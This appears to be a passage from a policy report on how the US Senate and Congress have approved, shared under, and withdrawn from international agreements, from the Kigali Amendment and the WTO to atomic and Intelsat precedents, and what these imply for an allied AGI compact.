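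The Senate also accepted payments to poorer countries under the ozone treaty. In 1991 it consented to an amendment that set up a fund, financed by developed countries, to help developing countries replace CFCs. The money paid for cuts abroad that protected Americans from skin cancer. Countries that receive money under Article 82 of the Law of the Sea Convention do nothing new in return, because they did their part decades ago by accepting larger continental shelves. A payment is probably easier to defend in the Senate when voters can see what it buys.

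### How the Kigali Amendment passed

Manufacturers replaced CFCs largely with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Protocol to HFCs. Developed countries must cut their production and use of HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries have longer. From 2033, parties must stop trading HFCs with countries that have not joined the amendment. American companies such as Honeywell and Chemours, which DuPont had spun off, sold newer refrigerants and wanted the amendment. Its supporters predicted 33,000 manufacturing jobs and $12.5 billion of investment over a decade, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *US Senate votes to ratify the Kigali Amendment*.

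In December 2020, before the Senate consented, Congress passed a law requiring the same 85% cut by 2036. Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from West Virginia, told senators that the law already gave officials all the powers they needed and that consent would add none, and she voted yes for that reason (Capito 2022, *Treaty Document No. 117-1*). The law followed the amendment's schedule, so negotiators abroad shaped an American statute before the treaty was binding on the United States.

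Republicans worried more about China, which the Protocol classes as a developing country and therefore gives more time to comply. Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan proposed a declaration that China is not a developing country, along with a condition that the Secretary of State ask the other parties to reclassify it. The Senate adopted their proposal by 96 to 0. Neither part gave China a new duty, but the proposal was an easy way to answer the objection. The treaty then passed with 21 Republican votes. It received 69 of the 96 votes cast, five more than it needed.

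Lee and Sullivan still voted no, as did most Republicans, including John Barrasso of Wyoming, who had chaired the committee that handled the 2020 law. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, objected that the amendment raised the price of air conditioning, helped China and gave up sovereignty over environmental rules (*AFP Statement on the Passage of the Kigali Amendment*, 2022). Some senators will accept a limit in an American statute, which Congress can repeal, but not the same limit in a treaty.

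Portman, who had helped stop the Law of the Sea Convention in 2012, voted for the Kigali Amendment. By then US law already imposed its costs, Ohio manufacturers could expect to benefit, and it created no new tribunal or organisation.

### Kyoto and the Byrd-Hagel resolution

According to Algya's *The Kigali Amendment* (2022), Kigali was the first climate treaty the Senate had approved in decades. The previous one was the UN climate convention of 1992, which set no binding limits on emissions. After that convention, negotiators began work on binding limits for developed countries only.

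In July 1997, five months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new emissions limits for developed countries without also setting them for developing countries in the same period. The resolution did not bind President Clinton, and some senators who voted for it favoured a climate treaty and wanted to give the negotiators more leverage.

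Most senators thought the Kyoto Protocol met neither condition. It required the United States to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 7% below the 1990 level, and set no limits for China or India. Clinton's government signed it in November 1998, but Clinton never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Obama later joined the Paris Agreement of 2015 without asking the Senate.

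Kyoto's exemption for developing countries cannot fully explain why it fared worse than the Montreal Protocol, which had given those countries ten extra years to comply. Cost is a better explanation. Only a few companies made CFCs, and several of them expected to sell the replacements. Carbon dioxide comes from burning coal, oil and gas throughout the economy, and in 1997 coal producers had no substitute to sell. Exempting competitors mattered much more when the limits were expensive. Some large companies supported action on climate change, but those facing losses were numerous and spread across many states, which helped opponents because 34 senators can block a treaty.

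### A treaty that changed no American law

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities imposed hardly any economic cost. George W. Bush's officials helped negotiate it, and the Obama administration signed it in 2009. Much of it resembles the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which bans discrimination in areas such as employment and public services. Supporters told senators that joining would require no change in American law and would encourage other countries to meet similar standards, helping disabled Americans travelling or working abroad. Veterans' organisations, the Chamber of Commerce and former President George H. W. Bush supported it.

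The committee added reservations protecting state powers and private conduct, and a declaration that courts could not enforce the treaty directly. The 61 to 38 vote in December 2012 still fell short of the required two-thirds.

Opponents had three main arguments.

- Many parents who teach their children at home feared Article 7, which makes the child's "best interests" a primary consideration in decisions about disabled children. They thought officials might use it to overrule parents. Supporters pointed out that American law already uses the same standard, for example in custody cases.
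- A committee of foreign experts would review the country's record and might read new duties into general phrases, including one on reproductive health that some senators linked to abortion. Its recommendations would not be binding, but opponents expected campaigners and judges to cite them.
- If the treaty really changed nothing, they saw little reason to accept outside review of laws that were already among the strongest in the world.

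Their concern about the states had some basis in law. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Congress may pass a law to carry out a treaty even where it might otherwise lack the power to legislate. Federal prosecutors had used the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention against a Pennsylvania woman who put irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and car. In 2014 the Court ruled for her by reading that law narrowly and left the 1920 decision in place. The disabilities treaty's reservation on state powers would have limited this risk, but a future Senate could have withdrawn it.

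Timing also counted against the disability rights treaty. In September 2012, 36 Republican senators signed a letter opposing a vote on any treaty in the session after the November election, when defeated and retiring members would still be voting. That was enough to block approval, whatever the treaty contained. Ayotte voted yes in December, although she had announced her opposition to the Law of the Sea Convention five months earlier. The committee approved the disability treaty again in July 2014, by 12 to 6, but it never returned to the floor.

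### Human rights treaties without a vote

Other UN human rights treaties have not got even that far.

| Treaty | Signed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | 1977 | Jimmy Carter submitted it in 1978, and the committee held hearings but never reported it |
| Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women | 1980 | Carter submitted it that year, and the committee approved it in 1994 and 2002 |
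| Convention on the Rights of the Child | 1995 | No President has submitted it |

Opponents of the economic covenant do not want a treaty to make health care and housing legal entitlements. Opponents of the women's convention object that the experts who monitor it have urged governments to relax abortion laws. Supporters answer that such advice is not binding, and that staying out weakens American criticism of other governments.

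Senators have approved human rights treaties when they could limit the effects at home. Between 1990 and 1994 they approved treaties against torture and racial discrimination and a covenant on civil and political rights, each with reservations and a declaration that courts could not enforce it directly. The disabilities treaty failed in 2012 despite similar conditions. By then far fewer Republicans were willing to vote for a UN treaty, even one that supporters described as extending American law to other countries.

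## How has the United States shared control of strategic technology with allies?

An allied AGI compact would require the United States to share a technology in which it leads, unlike treaties on the oceans, the climate and human rights, which set common rules. The closest precedents are atomic energy, which the United States first shared in 1943, and communications satellites, which it shared from 1964. None of the main agreements on these technologies was an Article II treaty, but Congress still had great influence because it wrote the statutes that forbade or authorised sharing.

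| Agreement | Route | Part Congress played | What allies could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Sole executive agreement | None | Britain could veto American use of the atomic bomb against other countries |
| Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 | Congressional-executive agreement | Changed the law to allow it, then reviewed the text | Nothing about American weapons |
| Intelsat interim agreement, 1964 | Congressional-executive agreement | Authorised it in a 1962 statute | Important matters, jointly with the United States |
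| Intelsat permanent agreement, 1971 | Congressional-executive agreement | Relied on the same statute | Most matters, with at least 60% of the votes |

### A British veto over the bomb

On 19 August 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which combined their countries' work on an atomic bomb (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. Lodge had insisted on a vote of Congress before the League could commit American troops, but Roosevelt gave Britain a veto over the bomb's use without one. In July 1945 Britain consented to its use against Japan.

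The United States was paying for most of the work, so Churchill gave up any claim to postwar industrial benefits beyond what the President considered fair, according to Arneson's State Department history, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Scientists working on the same part of the project could exchange research freely, but sharing information about building and running large plants required case-by-case approval from a joint body, the Combined Policy Committee.

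The agreement took effect on the day the leaders signed it, but the British government did not publish it until 1954, according to UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943). A few congressional leaders learned of the bomb project in 1944, when the War Department needed their help with its funding, but they may not have known of the promise to Britain. Brien McMahon, the Connecticut senator behind the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, later said that nobody had told his committee about the wartime agreements while it was drafting the law. In 1948 Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett prepared remarks for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, now in the US State Department's files, welcoming the fact that its members now knew the American position on cooperation, "as was not formerly the case". Probably very few members of Congress knew of the agreement in 1946,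 though the exact number is uncertain.

### How the 1946 Act ended sharing

The Senate passed McMahon's bill on 1 June 1946 without a recorded vote, and the House passed it on 20 July by 265 to 79. Most of the argument was about whether civilians or soldiers should control atomic energy, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But Section 10 barred exchanging information on its industrial uses with other nations until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. It made no exception for Britain or Canada, the wartime partners. News in February of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had made members more anxious about secrecy.

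One purpose of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* was a programme consistent with the country's international arrangements, but the Act counted only treaties approved by the Senate and agreements approved by Congress as arrangements. The Quebec Agreement was neither, so it gave Britain no protection.

Senators might have made an exception for Britain if they had known about Quebec, but that would not necessarily have restored cooperation, because President Truman's officials were already refusing it. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers had signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and American officials hesitated to help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. They also argued that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations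 and that the publicity might harm talks there. By 6 May 1946 a dispute had arisen over what "full and effective cooperation" meant, according to *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946). Truman told Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, that he had understood it to cover basic science and not the design of plants. No treaty text or Senate record existed to settle the question.

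The talks at the United Nations concerned far more ambitious sharing. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* started from an American commitment to seek international arrangements that would prevent the destructive use of atomic energy. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's representative at the talks, presented a plan based on that report. Under it, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous atomic activities everywhere and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a breach. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls were working.

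The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and the plan never came close to a Senate vote. It is therefore unclear whether senators who had approved the UN Charter partly because it gave the United States a veto would have given up that veto on atomic energy. The United Nations talks delayed sharing with allies, because American officials cited them as a reason to refuse Britain.

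### What Britain got for its uranium

Britain still had some leverage because it controlled part of the uranium supply. In July 1946 the two governments agreed to split new ore equally for the time being. Britain accumulated far more than it needed, while the American programme ran short. Arneson records that officials reopened talks in November 1947 after full consultation with the Joint Committee. Most of their aims concerned ore, but they also wanted to "tidy up the war-time agreements".

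Members of the committee had learned of the British veto earlier that year. Two leading Republicans, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, wanted it removed. Vandenberg's published papers later linked British concessions to Marshall Aid, the American programme to rebuild Europe. A member of Parliament asked Churchill about the claim in April 1954 (Hansard, 1954).

In January 1948 the governments agreed to a modus vivendi, an informal working arrangement that replaced the Quebec Agreement. Britain lost its veto, and the United States obtained most of the available ore. In return Britain received information in nine areas, as far as American law permitted. Arneson describes the 1946 Act as the "inhibiting factor" that kept the exchange narrower than the British wanted.

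The administration next tried to win Congress over to a fuller partnership. On 27 July 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and other senior officials met 11 members of the Joint Committee (US State Department, *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy*, 1949). Talks with Britain followed that autumn and failed in 1950, after Klaus Fuchs was exposed (Hewlett and Duncan, *Atomic Shield*). Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb with the British team, had passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

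### Why Congress changed its mind by 1958

Congress replaced the 1946 Act in 1954. The new law allowed agreements on civil atomic energy and let allies receive limited information about weapons, such as their size and effects, for planning a common defence. It still barred sharing weapon designs.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Later that month President Eisenhower and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan issued a declaration in which Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. The Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) describes the resulting 1958 amendment, which authorised the transfer of weapons information, certain weapon components, and reactors for naval propulsion. A country could receive sensitive design information only if it had already made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons.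 Britain, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and hydrogen bombs in 1957, was the only ally that qualified.

The condition made the change easier for members of Congress to accept. They were helping an ally improve weapons it already had, and the Soviet Union had them too, so the 1946 policy of protecting an American monopoly no longer made sense. They also kept a say in the decision. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after the amendment became law, and Congress then had 30 days to pass a resolution against it. Congress did not, and the agreement took effect on 4 August.

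The United States later transferred a reactor and its fuel for a British submarine. The agreement did not restore the veto Britain lost in 1948, and Britain cannot pass on what it receives without American consent.

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets the procedure Congress now uses to review such agreements. The President must determine that the cooperation does not pose an "unreasonable risk to the common defense and security", and he sends the text to both houses. If the agreement meets all the Act's requirements, it can take effect after 60 days of congressional session unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The President can veto that resolution, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, to block an agreement, whereas 34 senators can block a treaty. But if the President exempts an agreement from one of the requirements,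 Congress must pass a resolution approving it.

In 2014 the United States and Britain extended parts of their Mutual Defence Agreement until 2024. On 29 July 2024 President Biden sent Congress an amendment that removed the expiry date, according to the White House's *House Document 118-156* (2024). A House committee reported a bill to approve it on 24 September, according to US Congress' *Extending and Enhancing U.S.-U.K. Nuclear Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes Act* (2024). Senators Tim Kaine (Democrat), Deb Fischer and Tom Cotton (Republicans) and Angus King (independent) proposed adding the extension to the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. The amendment took effect on 14 November. Biden also used the Atomic Energy Act, the law behind the British agreement, to share naval reactors with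 Australia under AUKUS, a security partnership between the three countries. That agreement took effect in January 2025.

### Why the country shared satellites it could have built alone

The United States began sharing the atomic bomb during World War II, when it wanted British scientists. It needed much less help with communications satellites. Its lead was so large that the company it created to run them raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any partner had signed, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

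President Kennedy wanted a worldwide satellite system partly for prestige. The Soviet Union was ahead in the space race, and a network that reached poor countries would be a visible American success. AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States, had its own plans for satellites, but most of its traffic was with Europe and it had little commercial reason to serve poorer countries. A worldwide system also needed foreign governments to agree on radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory, and sharing ownership with them made that easier.

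The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 authorised the plan and created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to represent the United States in a system built with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies could own half the shares, and the public could own the other half. The President appointed three of the 15 directors and had to report to Congress each year, according to Comsat's chronology. President Johnson's Executive Order 11191 later gave the State Department a role in supervising the company's foreign dealings, according to The IT Law Wiki.

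Senators filibustered the bill because they thought it would hand a technology that taxpayers had funded to AT&T. Foreign partners were not their main objection. The Senate voted 63 to 27 to end the debate. Ending a filibuster then took two-thirds of the senators voting, so the bill won the same share of votes that an Article II treaty needs, although it was not a treaty.

### Treaty or executive agreement?

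Intelsat, the organisation that owned the satellites, rested on an agreement that was a treaty in international law but not in American law. Rein and Frank (1989), in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, classify the 1971 agreement as a congressional-executive agreement because Congress had authorised it in advance. They trace the authority to negotiate both the 1964 and the 1971 agreements to the 1962 Act.

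The interim agreement took effect on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature, without a further vote in Congress. Congress had approved the general aim in the 1962 Act, but the Act did not set the size of the American share or the voting rules, so officials and Comsat decided how much control to give away. *International Satellite Communications and the Law* describes Comsat, a private company, as the dominant participant in the 1964 negotiations.

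### Sixty-one per cent of the votes

Each member of Intelsat had a quota, based on its expected use, that set its votes and its share of costs and ownership. The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists Comsat's quota as 61.0%, slightly more than the 60.1% that Forethought reports. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Canada 3.75%.

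Ordinary decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, so Comsat could pass them even if every other member opposed it, provided enough of them attended. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5, a total of 73.5 at the starting quotas. If members had not agreed after 60 days, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 extra votes, a total of 69.5.

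| Members voting with Comsat | Total votes | Enough at first (73.5) | Enough after 60 days (69.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | No | No |
| Britain | 69.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes |

Western European members could therefore delay some important decisions but could not block them for good if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the Americans. The members other than Comsat had 39 votes in total, so they could never pass an important decision without it. New members could take at most 17% of the total, with everyone else's quota shrinking in proportion, so Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6% (83% of 61.0%). In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

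Allies also received a share of the income in proportion to what they had invested, and their companies could bid for contracts. When bids were equal in price, quality and speed, the committee tried to spread the work according to members' quotas. Members could use inventions made under Intelsat contracts royalty-free, but the duty to disclose inventions did not cover rocket or launch technology, which could also be used to deliver nuclear weapons. Comsat managed the system. A member could leave on three months' notice.

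European governments had considered building a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted these terms partly because the 1964 agreement promised new negotiations on a permanent arrangement, to be in place by 1970 if possible. The Americans expected to lose influence by then and cared most about the early choices. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above a fixed point on the Earth, which suited poorer countries because their ground stations were cheaper. The system reached every inhabited continent by 1969.

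### Giving up control by 1971

The new negotiations ran from 1969 to 1971. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, once two-thirds of the earlier members had joined, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The agreement capped any member's vote on the governing board at 40%, however much it used the system, and required Comsat to hand over management by 1979.

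The American veto also became weaker. Under Article IX, important decisions could pass with the support of either four or more governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. A member with 40% of the votes could by itself block the first route. Because of the second, the United States needed at least three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision.

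European governments also won the right to set up regional satellites, which the United States had tried to forbid. A member that wanted a separate system had to consult Intelsat and avoid doing it significant economic harm, but Intelsat's findings were only advisory. The United States later used this freedom itself when the Reagan administration decided in 1984 that private American satellites competing with Intelsat were in the national interest.

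The American share fell from a majority to at most 40% without another vote in Congress. A statute that authorises an agreement in general terms can leave negotiators free to make such a change. Senators who distrusted allied control of AGI would probably insist on writing a minimum American share into the law.

### How far do these precedents apply to AI?

Congress could control atomic sharing easily because the government owned the technology. The 1946 Act made it the owner of all fissionable material in the country, and companies worked on the bomb as its contractors. But private companies own the leading AI systems and can sell access to foreign customers unless the government stops them. An order from Congress to stop sharing would have to bind those companies as well as federal officials.

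Intelsat seems a closer precedent for AI in one respect, because Comsat was a private company. But Congress designed Comsat and wrote foreign partnership into its purpose before the company existed, whereas today's AI companies already have shareholders and strategies. A law that transferred control of their systems to an allied body could lead to claims for compensation under the Fifth Amendment's protection of private property. The companies could agree to share control by contract instead, but the government would then have to bargain with them as well as with its allies.

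Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AGI than they were in satellites. Intelsat's founders could share a telephone network while keeping rocket technology secret, and armed forces built separate satellites for classified messages. One AI model may both write business software and help plan a cyberattack. Forethought, which proposes Intelsat as a model for governing AGI, expects military uses to matter more for AGI than they did for satellites. Negotiators could imitate Intelsat's exclusion of rockets by letting allies use an AI system without giving them a copy. Allies would then need American permission to keep using it, a weaker position than Intelsat's members had as part-owners.

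The safeguards that Congress wrote for atomic energy would also work less well for AI models, because models can be copied. Agreements under Section 123 can give the United States a right to demand the return of nuclear material if the other country breaks certain conditions, and inspectors can weigh uranium and watch it leave. If an ally held a copy of an AI model, the United States could demand it back but would struggle to prove that no other copy remained.

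Allies have more to offer on AI than they did on satellites. Forethought points to two suppliers that the United States cannot currently replace, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-making machines. Britain's control of uranium in 1947 is a closer parallel than anything in Intelsat's history. It brought the American government back to negotiations, but the 1946 Act still limited what officials could offer. Congress didn't change the law for another ten years, and by then Britain had built its own bomb.

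## Do agreements last longer when the Senate has approved them?

The 1958 atomic agreement with Britain never went to the Senate as a treaty, and it is still in force. But presidents have withdrawn the United States from several treaties that senators approved almost unanimously. Allies relying on an American promise about AGI would want to know whether a two-thirds Senate vote makes that promise more likely to last than a statute would.

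### Joining the World Trade Organization by statute

In December 1994 Congress passed an ordinary statute approving American membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for most of the world's countries. The United States joined on 1 January 1995, which exposed its tariffs and subsidies to rulings by an international tribunal. Senators usually reject treaty clauses that allow such rulings, and opponents of the Law of the Sea Convention made its tribunals one of their main objections.

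After the Second World War, governments planned an International Trade Organization, but the Senate Finance Committee in effect defeated it, as its chairman recalled in the committee's *Open Executive Session to Consider Recommendations to Implement the Uruguay Round*. Governments relied instead on a provisional agreement that let a country block a ruling against it. Congress disliked this because American exporters could win a case and gain nothing. In the talks that created the WTO, Congress made a stronger system for settling disputes its first objective, according to a Clinton administration text published by The American Presidency Project.

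A dispute under the new system could go through four stages:

1. One member complains that another has broken the rules, and the two have 60 days to settle the matter.
2. If they fail, a panel, usually of three people, hears the case and issues a ruling.
3. Either side may appeal on points of law to the seven-member Appellate Body.
4. The ruling becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner may ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods.

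No ruling changes American law by itself, because the 1994 statute gives American law priority. But ignoring a ruling can be expensive. After Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies and gained the right to retaliate, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazil's cotton industry.

Clinton submitted the agreement under a law that let Congress approve or reject it but not amend or filibuster it. The House passed the bill by 288 to 146. According to Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 724*, the Senate passed it on 1 December 1994 by 76 to 24, nine votes more than a treaty would have needed. NAFTA had passed the Senate the year before by only 61 to 38, and would have failed as a treaty by five votes.

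Bob Dole, who was about to become majority leader, supported the WTO after Clinton promised to back a commission of American judges that would review rulings against the United States. If the commission had found three rulings unreasonable within five years, members of Congress could have forced a vote on leaving the WTO. Congress never passed the bill to create the commission.

Under section 125 of the 1994 statute, the administration must report on the costs and benefits of WTO membership every five years, and any member of Congress may then introduce a resolution withdrawing approval (Congressional Research Service, *The WTO Withdrawal Resolutions*). The House rejected such resolutions by 363 to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. Thomas Tiffany, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced another in April 2025, which was referred to committee, according to congress.wiki.

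Presidents have weakened the US commitment to the WTO without leaving it. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. In September 2026 the United States blocked the start of the selection process for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can't hear the case. The United States has belonged to the WTO for more than 31 years, but for nearly seven of them it has been able to avoid the rulings that made membership burdensome, without Congress ever voting on that change.

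### Can a statute replace the two-thirds vote?

Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, argued in 1994 that the WTO agreement had to go to the Senate as a treaty because the Constitution's treaty clause sets the only procedure for approving that kind of agreement. If a President can choose whichever route has the votes, the clause no longer lets a third of the Senate block a treaty.

Bruce Ackerman and David Golove, two other law professors, replied in 1995 that Presidents, Congress and the courts had accepted statutory agreements since the 1940s, and that this practice had changed the clause's meaning. John Yoo, who later served in George W. Bush's Justice Department, took a middle position, arguing that Congress can approve an agreement by statute if the subject falls within its lawmaking powers, as tariffs do, but that agreements on other subjects must be treaties.

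In *Treaties' End* (2008), Yale law professor Oona Hathaway argued that statutes should replace most treaties. She said that a statute is more democratic because the House votes on it too, and that a President would find it harder to leave an agreement that Congress had written into law. But *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) notes that 70% of a random sample of international agreements had withdrawal clauses, which a President could use whether the Senate alone or both houses had approved the agreement.

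The supporters of statutory agreements have largely won in practice. In 1987 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law carry weight with judges, wrote that under the prevailing view a statute can replace a treaty "in every instance". Its newer summary does not address the question. An appeals court refused to decide whether NAFTA had to be a treaty, so an allied AGI compact approved by statute would probably survive a similar lawsuit. Yoo's test would be easy to meet for rules on AI companies, since Congress regulates commerce, but harder for shared command of military systems.

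Judges have been less willing to uphold agreements that a President makes without any vote in Congress. In 1953 an appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada that restricted potato imports, reasoning that the power to regulate foreign commerce belongs to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) notes that this reasoning may not bind later courts, because the agreement also broke a procedure set by statute.

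### Iran and Paris

President Obama put two major agreements into effect without Congress voting to approve them. In the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment for up to 15 years, and the United States, five other powers and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions. The State Department called the deal a set of political commitments with no legal force. When a congressman asked why it was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Kerry had chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee when the disabilities treaty failed and the Law of the Sea Convention stalled.

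Kerry was almost certainly right about this deal. In March 2015, before the talks had finished, 47 of the 54 Republican senators signed an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next President could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen".

Obama could carry out the Iran nuclear deal because the law let a President waive the sanctions. Congress gave itself 60 days to review the deal and pass a resolution of disapproval. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on that resolution, two short of the 60 needed, so the deal went ahead. A treaty with 58 senators against it would have failed. Trump left the deal in May 2018, less than three years after it was concluded, and restored the sanctions without asking Congress.

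Negotiators wrote the 2015 Paris climate agreement with the Senate in mind. Each country designs its own emissions plan and is not obliged to meet the target in it. In the last hours of the conference, the Americans insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about developed countries' targets, because a legal duty would probably have required a Senate vote. Obama joined the agreement in 2016 on his own authority. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) classes it as a sole executive agreement, but other scholars think it fits none of the usual categories.

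Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Countries could not give notice of withdrawal during the agreement's first three years, and then had to wait another year for the withdrawal to take effect. The United States therefore remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. Congress had never approved the agreement, but its exit clause kept the United States in it for more than three years after Trump first announced he would leave.

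### Treaties that ended despite the Senate's consent

Five treaties that the Senate approved have ended for the United States since 2002, or are about to.

| Treaty | Senate's consent | How it ended | Years in force for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 88–2 in 1972 | George W. Bush withdrew in 2002 | 30 |
| INF Treaty | 93–5 in 1988 | Trump withdrew in 2019 | 31 |
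| Open Skies Treaty | 1993 | Trump withdrew in 2020 | 19 |
| New START | 71–26 in 2010 | Expired in February 2026 | 15 |
| UN climate convention | Unopposed voice vote in 1992 | Trump's withdrawal takes effect in February 2027 | 33 |

The ABM Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Bush wanted to build defences against smaller powers such as North Korea, so he withdrew after giving the required six months' notice. Trump left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and NATO allies supported him. They were much less happy when he left Open Skies, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

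No President withdrew from New START. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Senate consent cannot extend a treaty past its fixed end date, and replacing it requires a new agreement.

The climate convention is the clearest test, because no senator opposed it in 1992 and it required little of the country. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from it and from more than 60 other agreements and organisations. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) records the government's formal notice on 27 February, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. The administration had already stopped taking part. In 2025 it missed key meetings and did not submit an emissions report that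 the convention requires, as Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* describes.

These treaties lasted much longer than the Iran deal or America's first period in the Paris Agreement. But senators of both parties had supported them from the start, while most Republicans had opposed both of Obama's agreements. Broad support may explain both why the treaties won two-thirds of the Senate and why they lasted. If so, winning 67 votes in one favourable year would do little to protect an agreement once one party had turned against it.

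The Senate's consent may let a later President rejoin a treaty after the US has withdrawn. According to Just Security, the Senate's 1992 resolution on the climate convention remains in force unless the Senate repeals it, so a later President could rejoin without a new vote. Michael Gerrard of Columbia University told Inside Climate News, in *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate Whether*, that this question is unsettled. Nevitt and Patel calculate that a President taking office in 2029 could return the US to both the convention and the Paris Agreement within 120 days. A right to rejoin an AGI agreement with allies might not be worth much, because the allies could have built their own systems by the time the US returned.

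### Who may withdraw?

The Constitution describes how the United States makes a treaty but not how it leaves one. In December 1978 President Carter gave notice that he was ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, as part of establishing relations with the government in Beijing. Senator Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican, and other members of Congress sued in *Goldwater v. Carter*. A trial judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of each house. An appeals court reversed the ruling, and in December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the lower courts to dismiss the case.

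The justices could not agree on a reason. Four thought the case raised a political question that judges should not answer. Lewis Powell thought judges could answer it, but only after Congress had formally opposed the President. The Senate had debated a resolution on ending defence treaties but never gave it final approval. In 2002 a trial judge dismissed *Kucinich v. Bush*, a similar challenge by members of the House to the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

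Most legal scholars now accept that a President may withdraw from a treaty on his own if he follows its exit terms and neither the Senate's resolution nor a statute limits him. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues instead that leaving should take the same degree of approval from Congress as joining did. No court has adopted his rule.

A statute that limits withdrawal would weaken the President's position. Judges often start from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case about the seizure of steel mills, which said that a President's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. The 2023 law on NATO is meant to put the President in that position. It requires approval from the Senate or Congress before a withdrawal and forbids spending federal money to support one. Senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who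 later became Trump's Secretary of State, sponsored the proposal behind it.

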